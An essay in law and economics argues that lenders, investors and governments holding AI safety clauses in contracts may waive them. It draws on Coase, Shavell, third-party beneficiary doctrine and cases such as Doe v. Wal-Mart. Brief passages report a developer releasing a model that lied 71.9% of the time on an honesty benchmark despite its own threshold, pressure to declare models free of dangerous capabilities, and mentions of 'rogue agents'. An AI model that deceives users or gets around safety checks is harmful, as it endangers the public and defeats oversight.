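# Why contractual counterparties may not enforce AI safety terms that protect the public

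## Who holds the contract rights and who bears the harm

AI developers make safety promises in contracts as well as in public statements. An investor, lender, business customer or government can ask for such a promise as a condition of its funding or business, and can sue if the developer breaks it. Most of the people an unsafe model would hurt are not parties to these contracts, so their protection depends on whether the counterparty finds the promise worth enforcing.

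In a hypothetical loan agreement, a developer borrowing money to build a data centre promises the lender not to release any model that fails a named safety test. The developer is the *promisor*, the lender is the *promisee*, and everyone else is an *outsider*, or third party. The clause is a *safety term*, meaning one whose main effect is to reduce harm to people outside the contract.

If the developer releases a model that has failed the test, it commits a *breach*, and the lender can sue or use any other remedy in the loan agreement. Outsiders can't, because of *privity*, the rule that only the parties to a contract may sue on it. The rule has exceptions for outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit, though workers at Wal-Mart's suppliers tried to use one and lost. The lender can also excuse the developer by granting a *waiver*, before or after the release, with or without a fee, and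 it doesn't need the outsiders' consent. The harm they may suffer is an *externality*, meaning it falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

In *A New Case for Human Rights Due Diligence in Supply Chains*, the law professor Kish Parella distinguishes the harm outsiders suffer when both parties perform a contract as agreed from the harm they suffer when one party breaks it. Outsiders can do little about either, since they don't help write the terms and often can't sue to enforce them. The harm from releasing the failed model comes from a breach, but once the lender waives the term, the contract allows the same release to the same public.

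A prospectus likewise describes risks to the company and its investors. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public contains 69,800 words on risks, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, points out that harms such as job losses and rogue agents appear there as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti wants a second document that counts the harms to everyone else. Anthropic does have a legal duty that looks wider. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of "those materially affected by our conduct", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But a lender deciding whether to waive a clause doesn't owe that duty.

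### The promisee's choice

Suppose the developer wants to release a model that has failed the test, and offers the lender something for its consent. A lender that looks only to its own interests will enforce the clause when

**s·Δp·H + Δp·V + R > C + W**

The left side is what the lender expects to lose by waiving, and the right side is what it saves and gains.

- H is the harm a catastrophe would do to outsiders, in dollars.
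- Δp is the *added* chance of that catastrophe if the release goes ahead. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model anyway, blocking this one removes less risk, and Δp is smaller.
- s is the share of H that comes back to the promisee, for example through its other loans and investments.
- V is the promisee's stake in the developer, which the catastrophe would wipe out.
- R is what the promisee expects to lose in liability and reputation for having let the release through.
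- C is the cost of enforcing: lawyers, delay, and a quarrel with a borrower it may want to keep. (Where both sides value future dealings, as OpenAI and its investors do, the quarrel can matter more than the lawyers.)
- W is the concession the developer offers for a waiver, in cash or in better terms.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that H is $1 trillion, Δp is 0.1%, s is 0.5%, V is $10 billion, R is zero, C is $20 million and W is $100 million. The lender's share of the expected harm is 0.5% of 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $5 million. Its expected loss on its stake is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. So it weighs $15 million against $120 million, and waives. The outsiders' expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion ($995 million excluding the lender's share).

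If anything, these numbers overstate the lender's incentive to enforce safety terms. A $10 billion stake would be about 1% of Anthropic at the $965 billion value that Fortune (2026) gave in June, and actual loans can be much smaller. The investment firm Eagle Point is lending about $1.3 billion towards a Texas data centre for Anthropic, as part of a $16 billion package whose senior debt Google is backing (Dina, 2026, *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center*). A 0.1% chance of losing that entire loan is an expected loss of $1.3 million. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes the protections involved when lenders to an Anthropic-backed project in Norway got nervous in October 2026. These were high interest rates and a credit-rating provision, both of which concern repayment.

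What would reverse the result? The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change only this | Lender turns down $100 million if | Lender enforces, with no concession on offer, if |
|---|---|---|
| s (0.5%) | above 11% | above 1% |
| Δp (0.1%) | above 0.8% | above about 0.13% |
| H ($1 trillion) | above $22 trillion | above $2 trillion |
| V ($10 billion) | above $115 billion | above $15 billion |
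| R (zero) | above $105 million | above $5 million |
| C ($20 million) | no cost is low enough | below $15 million |

The right-hand column shows that the original lender would have waived without being paid, because $15 million doesn't cover the $20 million cost of enforcing. The shortfall is only $5 million, so a modest reputational risk or lower enforcement costs would be enough to make it enforce, so long as the developer had nothing to offer for a waiver.

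But the developer usually has something to offer, and it can raise W as high as the release is worth to it. If a few months' head start is worth $500 million, a reputational loss of $105 million will make the waiver more expensive but won't stop it. To be sure of enforcement, the left side has to exceed C plus the developer's whole gain from the release.

That gain can be large. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure" under its old rules to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher also cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and compute providers won't tolerate safety commitments that impede returns. If they are right,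 some promisees will want to waive those commitments without being asked.

Shareholders are the clearest example of counterparties that may not enforce safety terms. If a release raises the developer's value by 1%, a shareholder with a $10 billion stake gains $100 million, ten times the $10 million it expects to lose from the added risk to that stake. A larger stake increases both figures in proportion, so the $115 billion threshold in the table does not apply to a promisee that shares in the gains. An ordinary lender has more reason to be cautious because it receives only its principal and interest.

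Enforcement can also cost more than the word "test" suggests. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That was a voluntary policy, so nobody had a contract claim. A lender holding the imagined clause would have to fight the same argument in court, and C has to include the chance of losing. (A promisee might also use the breach to demand better terms for itself. When the demand exploits investments that the other side can't take back, economists call it hold-up, and it comes up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage limits.)

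### Why the outsiders don't pay for enforcement

The outsiders expect to lose about $1 billion, and a payment of a little over $105 million would be enough to get the lender to enforce. Why don't they pay it?

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) shows that someone with a legal right to cause harm will still take that harm into account if bargaining is free. In its example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's farm, and adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third steer costs the rancher $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to stop at two, and a rancher who keeps the third steer gives up that $3. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if it earns more than $3, so the herd ends up the same size and the legal right affects only who pays whom.

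In such a world, privity would hardly matter. A hundred million outsiders, each with an expected loss of $10, could raise the $105 million by paying $1.05 each. They could keep outbidding the developer until their offer reached their total expected loss, so the release would go ahead only if it was worth more than roughly $1 billion to the developer.

Coase called the assumption of free bargaining "very unrealistic" and listed the steps a real bargain requires: finding out whom to deal with, telling them that one wants to deal and on what terms, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. Most outsiders can't complete the first step, because loan agreements are often confidential. They won't know that the clause exists, who the lender is, or that the developer has asked for a waiver, and by the time they find out, the model may be public. Coase's own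 example was factory smoke, which may affect "a vast number of people". He thought direct government regulation might cost less in that case.

Publishing the clause would let outsiders know about it, but they would still have a reason to free ride. Suppose somebody sets up a fund to pay the lender for enforcing. If the fund succeeds, all hundred million outsiders are safer, including those who gave nothing, so each would rather the others paid. In textbook economics since Paul Samuelson, the expected result is too little of any such public good. Mancur Olson, as read in *Free Riding and Collective Action*, seems to have gone further and held that some public goods won't be provided at all.

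Even people who understand this may fail to agree to share the cost. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, modelled such an agreement as a two-stage game in which people first decide independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain perfectly. The outcomes ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient one did not survive even very small transaction costs. The fund helps show why. At $10 each, it takes 10.5 million people to cover $105 million. One more person makes no difference if only five million have joined, or if twelve million already have. Joining is worthwhile only for someone who expects their $10 to decide whether the fund reaches its target, and with millions of people hardly anyone can expect that.

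The lender and the developer face none of these obstacles when they negotiate the waiver. There are only two of them, they already know each other, and their lawyers are very likely in contact. A deal to protect the public would need millions of strangers to take part. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that bargains between two players in their model are efficient for those players whether or not participation is voluntary. With more than two players and voluntary participation, there are situations in which every equilibrium is inefficient for the players.

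Paying lenders to enforce safety terms also gives developers and lenders a reason to stage threatened breaches, which is a problem even for a well-funded charity willing to pay on everyone's behalf. Coase noted the same incentive in his example of a rancher, who might enlarge his herd to collect more for shrinking it.

### The ceiling on the developer's own loss

If the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would face an expected bill of $1 billion for the release, and would ask for a waiver only if the release was worth more than that. Tort law is supposed to produce this effect by making people pay for harm whether or not there is a contract. But a company can't pay more than it has, and limited liability generally protects its shareholders' other property.

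*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how injurers behave when their assets are less than the harm they could cause. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that care, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)·L, but a risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than L minimises x + p(x)·y. The injurer therefore spends too little on care, and spends nothing if y is small enough. It also takes on too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

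The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. Even an injurer who couldn't pay full damages may therefore find proper care worthwhile. But courts have to know what proper care is, and they may not for a new kind of model.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether AI developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but several startups plausibly could not. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, thought Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was a possible exception among the startups because it might be able to raise more money. By October 2026, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is enough to pay $20 billion but not the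 $1 trillion in the worked example, which is more than seven times its cash.

A developer can lose more than its cash, though. If the catastrophe destroyed Anthropic, its shareholders would also lose the value of its future profits, for a total of $965 billion, which is not far below the illustrative harm. For a company of that size, the ceiling may reduce compensation more than deterrence, since victims can't collect profits that the company will never earn or the value of staff who have left. Trout makes a related criticism of the basic model, which includes only current assets, and concludes that the race for market share distorts developers' behaviour at least as much as the ceiling does. For a startup with a few billion dollars, the ceiling is still very low.

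Insurance doesn't fill the gap. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause also has little reason to buy full cover. Shavell's injurer with $30,000, for example, would spend seven-tenths of the premium on liability that the injurer could never have paid anyway. Some AI companies further limit their liability by contract. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that providers of AI legal services often do this in their terms of service. A customer who does have privity may therefore still have little to sue for.

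Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that either requirement may improve decisions about risk but may also undesirably exclude some parties with low assets. He also found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it. Another remedy in the 1986 article is to extend liability to parties who have some relationship with the injurer, which reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A lender with a veto over releases has that control. If waiving made the lender liable for part of the harm, R would rise by Δp times that part. In the worked example, the lender would turn down the $100 million only if it faced more than $105 billion of liability. If the developer offered nothing, the lender would refuse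 to waive only if it faced more than $5 billion. Few lenders have $105 billion to lose, so the lender can be judgment-proof too.

### But a catastrophe would hit investors and customers as well

A $1 trillion catastrophe would also hurt investors and customers by harming their other holdings, their markets and their staff. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which include risks to the investors themselves. Why, then, would a counterparty need outside pressure to enforce a clause that also protects it?

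The inequality already includes these losses, with s·H as the damage to the promisee's other business and V as the damage to its stake in the developer. In the worked example, the lender would lose $5 billion in its other business and $10 billion on its stake, and it still waives because it multiplies that $15 billion by a 0.1% chance. The objection establishes that s is above zero. To turn down $100 million, the lender needs an s above 11%, which means more than $110 billion of losses outside the developer. A government that counted its citizens' losses as its own might reach that level, but most private firms won't.

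Having many counterparties share the exposure does not help much either. Suppose there are ten lenders like this one, with $150 million at stake between them. If enforcing would cost the group the same $20 million and mean forgoing the same $100 million concession, they ought to enforce, because their combined stake exceeds the $120 million they would give up. But each lender would rather the other nine bore the cost, so the group has the same free-rider problem as the outsiders, on a smaller scale.

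The objection is much stronger for a catastrophe that destroys everything. The term s·H + V then equals everything the promisee owns, and with a 0.1% added risk the promisee should refuse the $100 million once its total wealth passes $120 billion. Some of the technology companies in Trout's survey had market values in the low trillions. A lender worth $2 trillion would weigh an expected loss of $2 billion against $120 million, so it should enforce on purely selfish grounds.

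The counterparty will refuse the waiver only if it believes the 0.1% estimate. If it thinks the added risk is 0.005%, perhaps because it expects a rival to release something similar within weeks, its expected loss falls to $100 million and it waives the term. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to distinguish these estimates, and the developer asking for the waiver will have an argument for the lower one.

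## Wal-Mart's supplier code and the workers who could not enforce it

In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote a code of conduct called "Standards for Suppliers" and put it into its contracts with foreign factories. Suppliers had to follow local law and local industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. These terms were meant to protect the factories' workers, who had no contract with Wal-Mart. The supplier was the promisor and Wal-Mart was the promisee, like the lender in the hypothetical loan agreement.

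A paragraph headed "Right of Inspection" provided that Wal-Mart or its agent "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities", to implement and monitor the standards. A supplier that broke them, or refused an inspection, could lose all its outstanding orders.

In September 2005 a group of workers from supplier factories in five countries, among them China, Bangladesh and Nicaragua, took Wal-Mart to court in Los Angeles, as Kenny recounts in *Code or Contract*. They alleged that Wal-Mart knew its suppliers often violated its supplier code and didn't monitor them properly. According to their complaint, only 8% of Wal-Mart's audits in 2004 were unannounced, workers were often coached on how to answer the auditors, and inspectors were pressured to write good reports about bad factories. The workers also claimed that Wal-Mart's short deadlines and low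 prices forced suppliers to break the code.

The case never went to trial. Wal-Mart moved it to federal court and asked for a dismissal, so the judges had to assume the workers' factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support a legal claim. The district court decided they couldn't. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, agreed in *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009). No court established how bad the audits were, because on the judges' reading of the law it made no difference.

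### Why Wal-Mart owed the workers nothing

The workers sued Wal-Mart rather than the factories that employed them, presumably because Wal-Mart had money and could be sued in an American court.

The workers' main argument was that Wal-Mart had promised its suppliers to monitor them, and that the workers could enforce this promise because it protected them. The court found no such promise. The words about "affirmative measures" appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", in a document about what suppliers had to do. The same paragraph listed what a supplier would lose by breaking the standards, but no penalty for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The court concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without taking on a duty to do so.

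The court's reading makes commercial sense, because a factory has little reason to bargain for its customer's promise to audit it and would probably prefer not to be audited. The missing penalty seems like weak evidence for that reading, since contracts seldom attach a penalty to every promise, and "will undertake" does sound like a commitment.

The workers' fallback argument was that the suppliers had promised decent working conditions. The suppliers had, but they made that promise to Wal-Mart, and under California law an outsider can sue only the party that made the promise. The court noted an exception for promises to pay a debt that the promise's recipient owes the outsider, but Wal-Mart owed the workers no such debt. The court didn't need to decide whether the workers could have sued the factories under the code.

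The workers also argued that Wal-Mart was their joint employer. That would have required something like day-to-day authority over their work, and the court held that setting prices, deadlines and quality standards for a factory's goods falls well short of this.

The workers pleaded four versions of negligence, all of which required Wal-Mart to owe them a duty of care. In one, they argued that anyone who undertakes to protect other people must do it with reasonable care, and that Wal-Mart had undertaken to protect them by sending inspectors. The judges answered that Wal-Mart had only reserved the right to cancel orders if an inspection revealed a breach. Any inspections it made were "gratuitous" and didn't create a duty to protect anyone. The workers also claimed that Wal-Mart had been unjustly enriched by profiting from their mistreatment, but the court thought the connection between a factory's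 employees and the buyer of its goods was "too attenuated".

Under the reasoning in *Doe*, the liability part of R in the promisee's inequality is close to zero for a lender that holds a safety term, as long as the contract gives the lender a right to inspect but no duty to do so. A lender that promised to check the developer's safety tests might give outsiders grounds to sue, so a careful lender won't make that promise.

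The allegation about prices also suggests that Wal-Mart was receiving a version of W, the concession for a waiver. If low prices did cause the violations, Wal-Mart gained a little from tolerating them with every order. And the remedy it held was a poor one for the workers, since cancelling a factory's orders could cost them their jobs. (The Bangladesh Accord, which clothing brands later signed with unions, gave the workers' side a right of its own.)

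### From a $300 loan to the intended beneficiary

American law does let some people sue over a contract they aren't party to. Courts usually trace this exception to *Lawrence v. Fox* (1859), a dispute over a small debt. Open Casebook's *Third Party Beneficiaries* reprints the opinions. In November 1857, a man named Holly lent Fox $300. Holly said he owed Lawrence the same amount, due the next day, and Fox promised to pay Lawrence directly. When the money didn't arrive, Lawrence sued Fox, who objected that the two of them had no contract with each other. A jury awarded Lawrence $344.66 with interest. New York's highest court upheld the award six to two, on the principle that when one person makes a promise to another for the benefit of a third, the third may sue if it is broken.

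Judge Comstock, dissenting, thought Lawrence had no right under the arrangement because it was between Holly and Fox and "under their exclusive control". In his view, Holly could have changed his mind and told Fox to repay him instead, or forgiven the debt.

Lawrence was one named person with a claim to a fixed sum, but the majority's principle, taken literally, could extend to people with a much weaker connection to the contract. Courts have been trying to define its limit ever since. Epstein, Cook and colleagues (2016), in *An "App" for Third Party Beneficiaries*, found more than 500 judicial opinions on the question from the previous five years. The courts disagreed even about whether the intention that mattered was the promisor's, the promisee's, or both.

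Many courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential but non-binding summary of American contract law. Under section 302, someone outside the contract is an *intended beneficiary*, and can sue the promisor, if two conditions hold.

- Recognising the outsider's right must be "appropriate to effectuate the intention of the parties".
- Either performance must pay off a debt that the promisee owes the outsider, as in Lawrence's case, or the circumstances must indicate that the promisee intends to give the outsider the benefit of the performance.

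Everyone else who would gain is an *incidental beneficiary* and can't sue. If a developer hires a builder to put up an office block, the café next door will sell more lunches, but its owner has no claim if the builder abandons the job. The parties can also override the test by agreeing that nobody else may sue.

Outsiders do sometimes win with a promise that resembles a safety term. In ELR's summary of *Ratzlaff v. Franz Foods of Ark* (1971), a company had promised an Arkansas city to keep poultry offal, blood and other waste out of what it put into the sewers, and had negligently failed to do it. Landowners downstream counted as third-party beneficiaries of that promise. They had two advantages over Wal-Mart's workers and over the public in an AI case. Their claim was against the company that made the promise, and they were a limited group whose land lay along the water it was polluting.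 (The promisee was a city, and courts often apply a stricter rule to government contracts.)

California, where several leading AI developers have their headquarters, has its own version of the test. In the Supreme Court of California's *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019), Sharmalee Goonewardene claimed that her employer, a travel company called Altour, had underpaid her for years. She also sued ADP, which ran Altour's payroll, for breaking its contract with Altour. The court held that an outsider must establish three things:

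1. The outsider would in fact benefit from the contract.
2. Providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties. It isn't enough that they knew a benefit might follow.
3. Letting the outsider sue is consistent with the objectives of the contract and with the parties' reasonable expectations. They need not have thought about lawsuits when they signed.

Goonewardene failed on the second point because an employer normally hires a payroll company for its own benefit, to save money and avoid penalties. She also failed on the third, because Altour could sue ADP itself if payroll mistakes made Altour liable, and employees could already recover their full wages from Altour. If every client's employees could sue too, payroll companies would have to charge more, which neither side of the contract would want.

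The court contrasted this with *Lucas v. Hamm*, a 1961 case in which it had allowed people named in a will to sue the lawyer who allegedly drafted it badly. The lawyer's client had died, so letting the beneficiaries sue was the only way to carry out the client's wishes.

### Cancelling an outsider's right

Even an intended beneficiary can lose the right before using it. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the promisor and promisee can change or cancel it by a later agreement, unless their contract rules this out. They keep that power until the beneficiary does one of three things:

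- materially changes position in justifiable reliance on the promise
- sues on the promise
- assents to it at the request of the promisor or promisee

This is a compromise with Comstock. Holly and Fox could have changed their plan until Lawrence relied on it, for example by spending money because he expected the $300. The Ninth Circuit (2004) explained in a dispute over an easement that the beneficiary must change position before hearing about the modification. Illinois adopted section 311 in a 1997 case. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarises cases for students, the reason was freedom of contract, which the previous rule appeared to restrict.

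Parties can also keep the power to change or cancel the outsider's right. Core2Learn's *Third-Party Beneficiaries* gives the example of a standard insurance policy, which lets the policyholder replace the beneficiary or surrender the policy for cash. Since 1872, California's Civil Code has let an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit "at any time before the parties thereto rescind it".

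For an AI safety term, section 311 could be a bigger obstacle than section 302. Even if a court agreed that the public was an intended beneficiary of the clause against releasing a model that fails its test, the developer and lender could cancel the clause the day before the release. Members of the public can't rely on a confidential clause, and nobody will have asked for their assent. They could sue, but they have little to sue about until the developer breaks the promise or announces that it will.

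Publishing the clause would help only a little, because most people would carry on as before after reading it. A hospital that gave up its backup system because of the clause might have a case for reliance. The easiest way to secure the right is for the developer to ask someone, perhaps a safety charity that the clause names as a beneficiary, to assent on the day the developer signs the loan. The developer would do this only if it wanted to or if the lender insisted.

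### The English alternative

English courts resisted outsiders' claims for much longer. In *Beswick v. Beswick*, which Open Casebook also describes, Peter Beswick handed his small trucking business to his nephew, who promised to pay Beswick's widow an annuity after Beswick died. The nephew made one payment and stopped. The widow won in the House of Lords because she was also the executrix of her husband's will and could sue on behalf of his estate. A law reform committee had recommended in 1937 that people in her position have their own right to sue, but the UK Parliament did not grant it until the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*.

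Under the Act, outsiders can enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. They can also enforce a term that "purports to confer a benefit" on them, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties didn't intend them to enforce it. The contract must identify them by name, class or description, though they needn't exist when the parties sign. Outsiders get the same remedies as a party, including injunctions.

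Mizrahi (1999), in *Third Parties Gain Right To Enforce Project Contracts*, thought third parties would find it easier to assert rights in England than in the United States, because in England, once a term purports to benefit a third party, the contracting parties must show that they didn't intend to give that party a right to sue.

| | Restatement (Second), United States | 1999 Act, England |
|---|---|---|
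| Starting point | The outsider must show that the parties intended the benefit | A term that purports to benefit the outsider is enforceable unless the contract points the other way |
| What stops the parties cancelling | Reliance, a lawsuit, or assent that one of them requested | Assent that reaches the promisor, or reliance that the promisor knew of or should have foreseen |
| Can the contract change these rules? | Yes | Yes |

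The difference over assent could matter a lot for a safety term, because English law lets a third party assent without being invited to. If the loan agreement were under English law and its safety clause expressly benefited "residents of the United Kingdom", any resident who had read it could write to the developer and assent. Once the letter arrived, the developer and lender couldn't agree to remove that resident's right without the resident's consent. Since a developer can hardly release a model to everyone except that resident, a single letter might be enough to block the waiver, if the court was willing to grant an injunction and not just damages. The lender's reluctance to sue wouldn't matter, because the resident would be suing in their own right.

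Parties can prevent this with very little drafting. They can reserve the power to change the term without the outsider's consent, and the Lord Chancellor's Department confirms in its explanatory notes to the Act that they can limit the outsider's right or attach conditions to it. Mizrahi presumed that a general "no third party rights" clause would stop the Act from applying at all, and warned that careless parties might create rights by accident and then be unable to amend them. A cautious lawyer therefore has good reason to exclude outsiders from every contract.

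The Act might have helped the suppliers' workers bring claims against their employers, since a promise to pay legal wages seems to benefit the people who earn them. But it gives people outside the contract a claim only against whoever made the promise. To bring a claim against Wal-Mart, the workers would still have needed a promise by Wal-Mart.

### An AI safety term under these tests

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has failed the test named in the developer's loan agreement. The lender has decided to do nothing, and a California resident asks a court to stop the release. Assume also that California law governs the loan, although lenders often choose New York law.

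*Doe* would be a serious obstacle to a suit against the lender for failing to enforce the terms. The resident should instead sue the developer, which made the promise. Unlike in an ordinary negligence case, the resident could go to court before anyone got hurt, and wouldn't have to prove what proper care requires for a new kind of model, because the contract already specifies the test.

The resident easily meets the first part of California's test, because a safer model benefits them. The second part depends on why the lender wanted the clause. If it was worried that lawsuits and scandals might stop the developer from repaying, protecting the public was a side effect, and the resident is an incidental beneficiary. An opening statement in the agreement that the clause exists to protect the public would help the resident's case, but it would be unusual for a lender to have that purpose.

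On the third part, the resident has a better argument than Goonewardene had. The Supreme Court of California saw no need for her claim because Altour could sue ADP, and Altour would have had a reason to, since its employees could make it pay for ADP's mistakes. The lender has no such reason, because outsiders can't make it pay and the developer may be offering $100 million for its consent. In practice the resident is closer to the heirs in *Lucas v. Hamm*, who had nobody else to enforce the promise.

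The developer would reply that it never agreed to face a hundred million possible plaintiffs, and that no lender would have wanted a borrower exposed to them. This argument would probably persuade a court that rejected Goonewardene's claim partly because payroll companies would have had to charge more. A narrower right might survive, such as one that let a single named representative seek an order delaying the release but not damages. But the parties would have to write that right into the agreement.

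Many contracts expressly exclude third-party beneficiaries. Epstein and colleagues report that practitioners' guides recommend such clauses for commercial contracts and that courts often enforce them. In one of their examples, a cruise passenger named Wolf tried to sue under a contract between the cruise line and a tour operator. The contract required the operator to obtain insurance before running tours, which Wolf argued showed an intention to benefit passengers. But another clause denied third persons "any remedy, claim, right, or action", and the Florida judge ruled against Wolf. A federal court in Utah likewise treated such a disclaimer as decisive.

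The insurance requirement in Wolf's case is fairly similar to an AI safety term. If a developer's loan or customer agreement contained the same exclusion, a court could accept that the safety clause helps the public and still refuse to let members of the public enforce it. The exclusion takes only a sentence to write, and neither party has much reason to object to it.

### Should outsiders have stronger rights?

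Parella (2021), in *Protecting Third Parties in Contracts*, argues that the law is inconsistent. Companies depend on outsiders to make their contracts work, because communities and trade networks share information about who can be trusted and make cheating riskier. Yet when a contract hurts those outsiders, the law treats it as a private matter between the parties. Parella would require the parties to take account of harm to outsiders whenever they could reasonably foresee that *performing* the contract would create a risk of physical harm.

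That would have fit part of the Wal-Mart complaint, because the workers alleged that the prices and deadlines in the supply contracts caused the abuses. It would have helped less with workers whose only loss was unpaid wages. It could also apply to an AI waiver, because the waiver is an agreement to allow the release, and a failed safety test makes the danger hard to call unforeseeable. The lender would then risk liability, and R would rise.

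It is hard to decide how much the parties must take the public into account. A court would have to judge this after a disaster, when the warnings look obvious. Lenders might also respond by asking fewer questions, since a lender that has never seen a safety test can more easily claim that it foresaw nothing. This could leave the public with fewer safety terms than before.

Aditi Bagchi makes a more modest proposal, which Fordham Law School summarises as having courts read ambiguous contracts in the way that avoids harming third parties. Contract law already bans some harmful terms, and outsiders can sometimes sue on other grounds, but Bagchi argues that this leaves many of their interests unprotected. Under the proposed rule, the judges in *Doe* might have read "will undertake affirmative measures" as a promise. The rule would also help in a dispute like the one over xAI's honesty threshold,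 which the company said didn't apply to a coding model. If a lender's contract included that threshold and the wording was unclear, the court would apply it to the coding model, which would raise the lender's chance of winning and lower C, its cost of enforcing.

But a better reading of the contract doesn't help the public if the lender doesn't want to sue. It also can't override clear words, so developers would write clearer exceptions over time. Under Bagchi's rule, a court may also sometimes give a contract a meaning that neither party intended, which makes contracts less predictable for everyone who signs them.

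*Broadcast Contracting* (Geis 2012) argues that outsiders should be able to sue under a contract only if it explicitly grants them that right. Geis's main aim is predictability. Hundreds of cases about outsiders' rights reach the courts each year, in part because judges have to guess at the parties' intentions under a vague standard. Geis also regards explicit grants as a powerful tool, because a promisor can take on obligations to a huge number of people at once by making a single contract with one willing counterparty. An AI developer could use such a grant to make a public safety promise legally binding without negotiating with the public.

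Explicit grants would also address the developer's complaint about unexpected plaintiffs, since the developer could limit who may sue and for what, and charge for the risk. But people whom nobody thought to include could not enforce the contract. The landowners in *Ratzlaff* might have lost under Geis's rule if the company's contract with the city did not expressly give them the right to sue.

In *Third Party Beneficiaries and Contractual Networks*, Schwartz and Scott studied groups of businesses that work on a shared project through many separate contracts. They found that courts tended to honour an outsider's claim when the contracting parties could probably have priced it in advance, and when the outsider had lost a lot by relying on the promise. Courts refused relief when the parties could identify the class of people who might benefit but not every person likely to be in it. Schwartz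 and Scott concluded that courts protect outsiders less often than they should.

The public in an AI case fits almost exactly the pattern in which courts refuse to let third parties enforce a contract. Everyone knows roughly who belongs to the class, but nobody can list its members, few of them will have relied on the clause, and the developer can't reliably estimate the losses from a catastrophe. More generous courts could help businesses in a network, which often know one another and can estimate their losses, without helping the public. An express grant of enforcement rights avoids guessing who the parties had in mind, but the developer and the lender would have to write it, and they could no longer freely trade the clause for $100 million later. A lender that cared enough to ask for a grant would probably have enforced the clause anyway, so the grant is most useful if the lender later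 changes its mind or sells the loan to someone who won't enforce the clause.

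## Two government contracts the public could not enforce

A government should have more reason than a lender to enforce a safety term, because its own citizens are among the people who would get hurt. If it counted all their losses as its own, it would refuse the waiver in the worked example. Governments also buy AI systems, some for military use, so they can ask for safety terms. But the officials in charge may be short of staff, badly want the product, or have lost interest since they signed. Citizens might then want to enforce the contract themselves, but American courts usually won't let them.

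### The warehouse and the water company

The city of Rensselaer, New York, had a contract with a waterworks company. The company supplied water for flushing sewers, sprinkling streets, and use in schools and public buildings, and it supplied fire hydrants for $42.50 a year each. It also sold water to homes and factories at rates that the contract capped.

While the contract was in force, a fire spread from a building to the H.R. Moch Company's warehouse and destroyed it and everything inside. Moch sued the water company. According to its complaint, the water company was promptly told of the fire and had the equipment to supply enough water to stop it, as it had promised the city, but the pressure stayed too low.

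New York's highest court dismissed the claim without a trial in *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). Open Casebook's *Part VI. Third Parties* reprints Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion.

Moch relied on *Lawrence v. Fox*, the case about the $300 loan. Cardozo thought it didn't apply, because a city has no legal duty to protect its inhabitants from fire, whereas Holly owed Lawrence money. Moch therefore had to show that the water company intended to be liable to individual residents as well as to the city, and Cardozo found no sign of that. A benefit to the public couldn't be enough, because nearly every sensible city contract has one. If it were, a visitor who caught a cold in an unheated public building could sue the company that had promised the city fuel.

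Cardozo also worried about how large the damages could be. Under New York law at the time, someone who carelessly started a fire had to pay only the owner of the first building, not the owners of the buildings it spread to. If Moch won, a company that failed to help put out a fire could owe far more than the person who lit it, perhaps for a whole city. He didn't believe any company would take on that risk for such a small fee.

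Moch also argued that the company, having begun to supply the hydrants, had to do so carefully. Cardozo answered that the law treats launching "a force or instrument of harm" differently from withholding a benefit. A surgeon who operates for free and forgets to sterilise the instruments has injured the patient, but a water company that lets the pressure drop has only failed to help. He left open whether the company would be liable if it had acted with malice or reckless indifference. Moch's last claim, under the statute requiring water companies to serve the public, failed because the company owed that duty only to those it refused to serve.

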